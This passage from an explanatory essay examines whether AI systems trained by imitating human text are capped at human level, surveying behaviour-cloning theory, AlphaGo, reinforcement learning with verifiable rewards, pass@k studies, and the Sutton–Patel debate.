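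Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the pessimistic theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Suppose a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and an imitator has probability δ of departing from the demonstrator's behaviour at least once during the task. If the total reward is between 0 and R, the imitator's average reward can be at most Rδ lower than the demonstrator's.

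A longer task gives the imitator more chances to depart from the demonstrator, which seems to make δ larger. But each recording of a longer task also contains more decisions to learn from. If the same rule governs every decision, twice as many examples per recording can halve the error at each step, and δ stays the same. Foster and colleagues prove that, when an imitator minimises log loss, the shortfall in reward is at most about

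R × log(number of possible rules) / (number of recordings).

With a million possible rules and 1,000 recordings, this is about 1.4% of R, ignoring constant factors. The formula doesn't include the task's length, T, but length still matters if R grows with it, as it does when every step earns a reward. The loss then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This result requires that the demonstrator's rule is among those the imitator could learn. The guarantee is also weaker when demonstrators act partly at random, as writers do. So the theory shows that errors don't inevitably grow rapidly under imitation, but it doesn't establish that language models avoid compounding errors.

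### Which ceilings imitation has passed

Imitators can beat the average demonstrator and, under the right conditions, the best one. The chess network trained on human games by players rated up to 1000 outplayed all of them. But its rating of about 1500 was only about average for Lichess, where the mean was 1525 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied it. None of these experiments produced a pure imitator that could outplay the strongest people, and averaging away random mistakes probably helps less as the demonstrators improve.

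The evidence on the super-strong standard comes mainly from the experiment with invented facts. With chain of thought, the model answered most of the two-step questions that none of its experts could answer. People can do this too if they read what several experts have written, but nobody can read as much as a language model does. The model that predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists may have had a similar advantage, although it may also have used clues in the abstracts.

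In 2023, Cunningham had difficulty finding clear examples, in ordinary use, of systems outperforming the people they imitate. This was partly because people had supplied the correct answers for many tests, so a system that gave better answers than theirs would have lost marks. On some questions, such as what a sentence means to English speakers, people's judgement is the right answer, so a system can't improve on it.

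Abreu and colleagues say that their taxonomy doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, and Edwin Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A good imitator will give very little probability to a chess idea that no player in the training games has considered, and lowering the temperature makes the imitator even less likely to play it. The ceiling argument is wrong if it means that an imitator can't surpass any one person. It is more convincing as a claim that progress from imitation will slow once a model has removed people's random mistakes and combined what different people know.

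## What training beyond imitation shows about the limit

The ceiling argument is about systems that only imitate, but developers of the strongest language models of 2026 first train them to predict text, then reward them for reaching answers that a program can check. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this second stage as a standard way to turn a base model into a strong mathematical reasoner. So if one of these models does something that no person could do, we still don't know whether imitation alone could have achieved it.

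Comparing models before and after the second stage gives some indication of where their abilities came from. If rewards only make a model more reliable at what it could already do, the ability came from the earlier training. But if rewards add abilities that the base model lacked, the success of today's systems is much weaker evidence about what imitation can achieve.

### Learning from checked answers

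Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer collects problems with known answers, or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The process repeats with the updated model.

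Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out a common version, which weights each attempt by

A = (r − r̄) / σ.

Here r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that problem, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

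When only the final answer is graded, an argument that no mathematician would think of gets full credit if it reaches the right answer, and so does a bad argument that gets there by luck. A pass-or-fail reward also provides at most one bit of information for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas next-token prediction corrects the model at every token.

The method also needs some successes. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, all eight attempts in a batch will fail more than 99.9% of the time.

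### Go with and without human games

Google DeepMind's Go programs allow a direct comparison between starting from human play and starting from nothing. AlphaGo began with imitation. One of its networks learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, and predicted their moves 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, until it won more than 80% of games against the original. The full system, which also searched ahead, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

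AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games and started with random moves. At each turn, a search looked for a better move than the network's first suggestion, and the network learned to choose the better move and to predict the winner. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting training. Similarly, in chess, Maia predicts human moves better than Leela but plays worse.

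Human games were unnecessary in Go, but every game of Go has a winner, so even two programs that move at random receive a useful reward from their first game. By contrast, a program that writes random tokens will practically never produce a correct proof. Language models need another way to reach their first successes, and so far that has been imitation.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward-trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

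pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and reward training then raises its success rate on A to 90% but reduces its rate on B to zero.

| | Base model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt (pass@1) | 6% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts (pass@256) | 99.7% | 50% |

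The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the base model's abilities limited what this kind of training could achieve.

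With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school word problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

Even so, pass@k can make a base model look more useful than it is. Someone with 256 attempted proofs and no way to check them can't tell which one is right, so making a rare success common is a real improvement. With enough attempts, even random typing would solve every problem, so pass@k is informative only when k is fairly small.

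In the same study, a model trained on worked solutions by a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of attempts. So imitation added something that training with rewards had not, because the model it imitated was stronger.

### Gains that the average can hide

An average can fall even if a model has learned to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that most reward training goes into problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's approaches less varied, so that it no longer solves some other problems.

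Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their method doesn't subtract the average reward, so each failed attempt still counts against the approach it used, and the model shifts towards other approaches. This is good evidence that rewards can extend what a model can solve, but weaker evidence that any particular problem was beyond the base model, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will fail 256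 times in a row about 60% of the time.

Longer training may also help. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest on tasks the starting model did poorly on.

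In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on another model's worked solutions to them, and then returned to reward training. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new ability may have come from the worked solutions, though there were only 20 per round.

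### What counts as a new ability

A model can fail at a long problem even if it has a fair chance of getting each step right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem in which a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the figure for each step to 70%, this becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In the paper's experiments, models trained only on single steps in artificial algebra systems went on to solve problems of two to five steps that they could not solve before.

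They call this a new ability. But a model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "new" means, since that depends on how many attempts we allow before we say that the model can't do something.

Results are also mixed on whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and found forms of solution that the training had not included. In *Select and Improve* (2026), rewards extended a model's ability to chain problems together if it had already seen two-part examples. Without those examples, rewards produced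 no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill. Wang and colleagues' models may have learned to chain steps from their original training text, in which case only mistakes within the steps limited them.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports that reward training made models much better at separate mathematical skills. But they usually failed when a problem required two skills at once, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

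*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Rewards for problems of this length made the models more reliable on them but didn't raise pass@128. Rewards for problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of up to 20 operations. Rewards for the hardest problems worked less well because the models almost never solved them.

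The earlier training also had to include some examples from the subject area. In another test, the problems used an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Training with rewards failed to transfer the skill when simple examples from the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, but succeeded when they made up 1%. These models had only 100 million parameters and a very narrow training set, so the exact figures probably won't apply to large language models.

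### What changes inside a reward-trained model

In a 2026 study, Siyu Zhang and colleagues compared a base model with 4 billion parameters to its reward-trained version on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The two models preferred different next tokens at only about 4% of positions. The researchers had the base model write the solutions but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed, and compared this with other ways of helping the base model.

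| How the solutions were produced | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own likeliest token wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

A few choices therefore account for most of the improvement, and forcing a single opening word produced about a third of it. But one token can change everything after it. With the borrowed tokens, the base model wrote solutions nearly twice as long, which gave it many more forward passes. It also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model, so a model may be able to gain accuracy without losing variety.

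The experiment also tested a claim that the right sampling method can replace reward training. Sampling at a low temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) instead describes a method that favours whole solutions with high probability under the base model, and reports that it matches or sometimes exceeds the accuracy of a reward-trained model. Siyu Zhang and colleagues found that this method raised scores by 2 to 4 percentage points on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME, at least with solutions of limited length. On hard problems, the trained model was therefore not simply choosing solutions that were already likely under the base model.

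Other results suggest that reward training changes little. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a model got right only after reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in a small model's solutions and used probes to detect them from its activations. The probes worked about equally well at all 13 points tested during reward training, so the model's representation of these mistakes hardly changed. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the knowledge was already there. But that gain is only three problems out of 128, and their first test came after reward training had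 begun. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in reward training and clear by the end.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. The evidence indicates that ordinary reward training mostly makes a model more likely to solve problems it could already sometimes solve, though it can also add solutions to problems slightly too hard for the base model. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and far less training than leading developers can run, so they don't establish a limit on what reward training could add.

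### Is imitation a good place to start?

If reward training needs occasional successes, a model that has learned from people has an advantage. In their September 2025 interview, Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning reasonable first ideas about how to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience.

Sutton disagreed, saying that a prior has to be a first guess at some truth, and that a system with no goal has no right or wrong thing to say. He also argued that, in the history of AI, methods built on human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that learn from experience and computation. He accepted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice researchers become attached to it.

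Sutton's first objection is weak once a developer adds a checker. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the objective the model was first trained on, and a model trained on many proofs will pass the checker more often than one that wasn't. His historical argument is harder to answer, and AlphaGo Zero fits it well.

Patel also suggested that next-token prediction is a kind of reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, because the model guesses and then learns whether it was right. He developed this in an October 2025 reply, arguing that imitation and learning from rewards are continuous with each other. The mathematics is similar, since both methods make some tokens more likely and others less likely. But in next-token prediction the model always continues a person's text, while in reward training it continues its own, so only reward training teaches it to deal with the consequences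 of its own choices, including its mistakes.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks children learn a great deal by copying adults, while Sutton sees infants trying things out, with nobody showing them how to move their eyes or hands. Patel gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. It is a large concession on the question of where to start, because mathematics and programming are more like hunting seals than like moving your eyes.

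Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue in "The Era of Experience" (2025) that human data can't take AI much further and that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. For example, a system that had learned to reason only from people who lived thousands of years ago might explain events by spirits, and it would have to test its ideas against the world to do better. One of their examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs a program can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. This supports their view that experience can go far beyond human data, but it also supports Patel, because AlphaProof learned from human proofs first.

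A different objection is that imitation is a poor way to learn. Suppose a forecaster looks at a clear sky and tells an apprentice, "Rain by noon." A good apprentice asks why. One who automatically said the same thing under the next clear sky would understand less than before. Predicting what the forecaster will say is useful, but a base model also starts to say whatever it learns to predict.

One reply is that language models do more than repeat. Training on human-written computer code makes them better at many other tasks. Even if brains don't learn this way, the data may still be useful to developers. Go programs that relied on human knowledge were already strong before AlphaGo, and programs took years to go from the level of weak players to that of the best. If language models follow the same path, they could take over a lot of human work before a method that relies less on human knowledge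 overtakes them.

### What results in mathematics can show

Reward-trained models have advanced furthest in mathematics, as we would expect given that programs can check so many answers there. Patel reminded Sutton that language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

If a system that started by imitating people correctly proved something no mathematician could prove, it would refute the idea that such a system must stay at their level. The proof would be evidence about the whole process, which may include text prediction, rewards, long chains of thought, and a program that runs many attempts and keeps the best. It wouldn't show how much of the proof the base model could have found by itself. Researchers could test this by giving the base model the same problem, the same checker and a very large number of attempts. If it failed, it would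 be hard to tell whether it had no chance of success or a very small one, such as one in a billion.

The base model would also have to imitate only people. Web pages now contain many solutions written by reward-trained models, and a network trained on those pages learns to imitate both these models and human writers. Training on a stronger model's solutions can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, so researchers would need a base model whose training text was written before such solutions became common.
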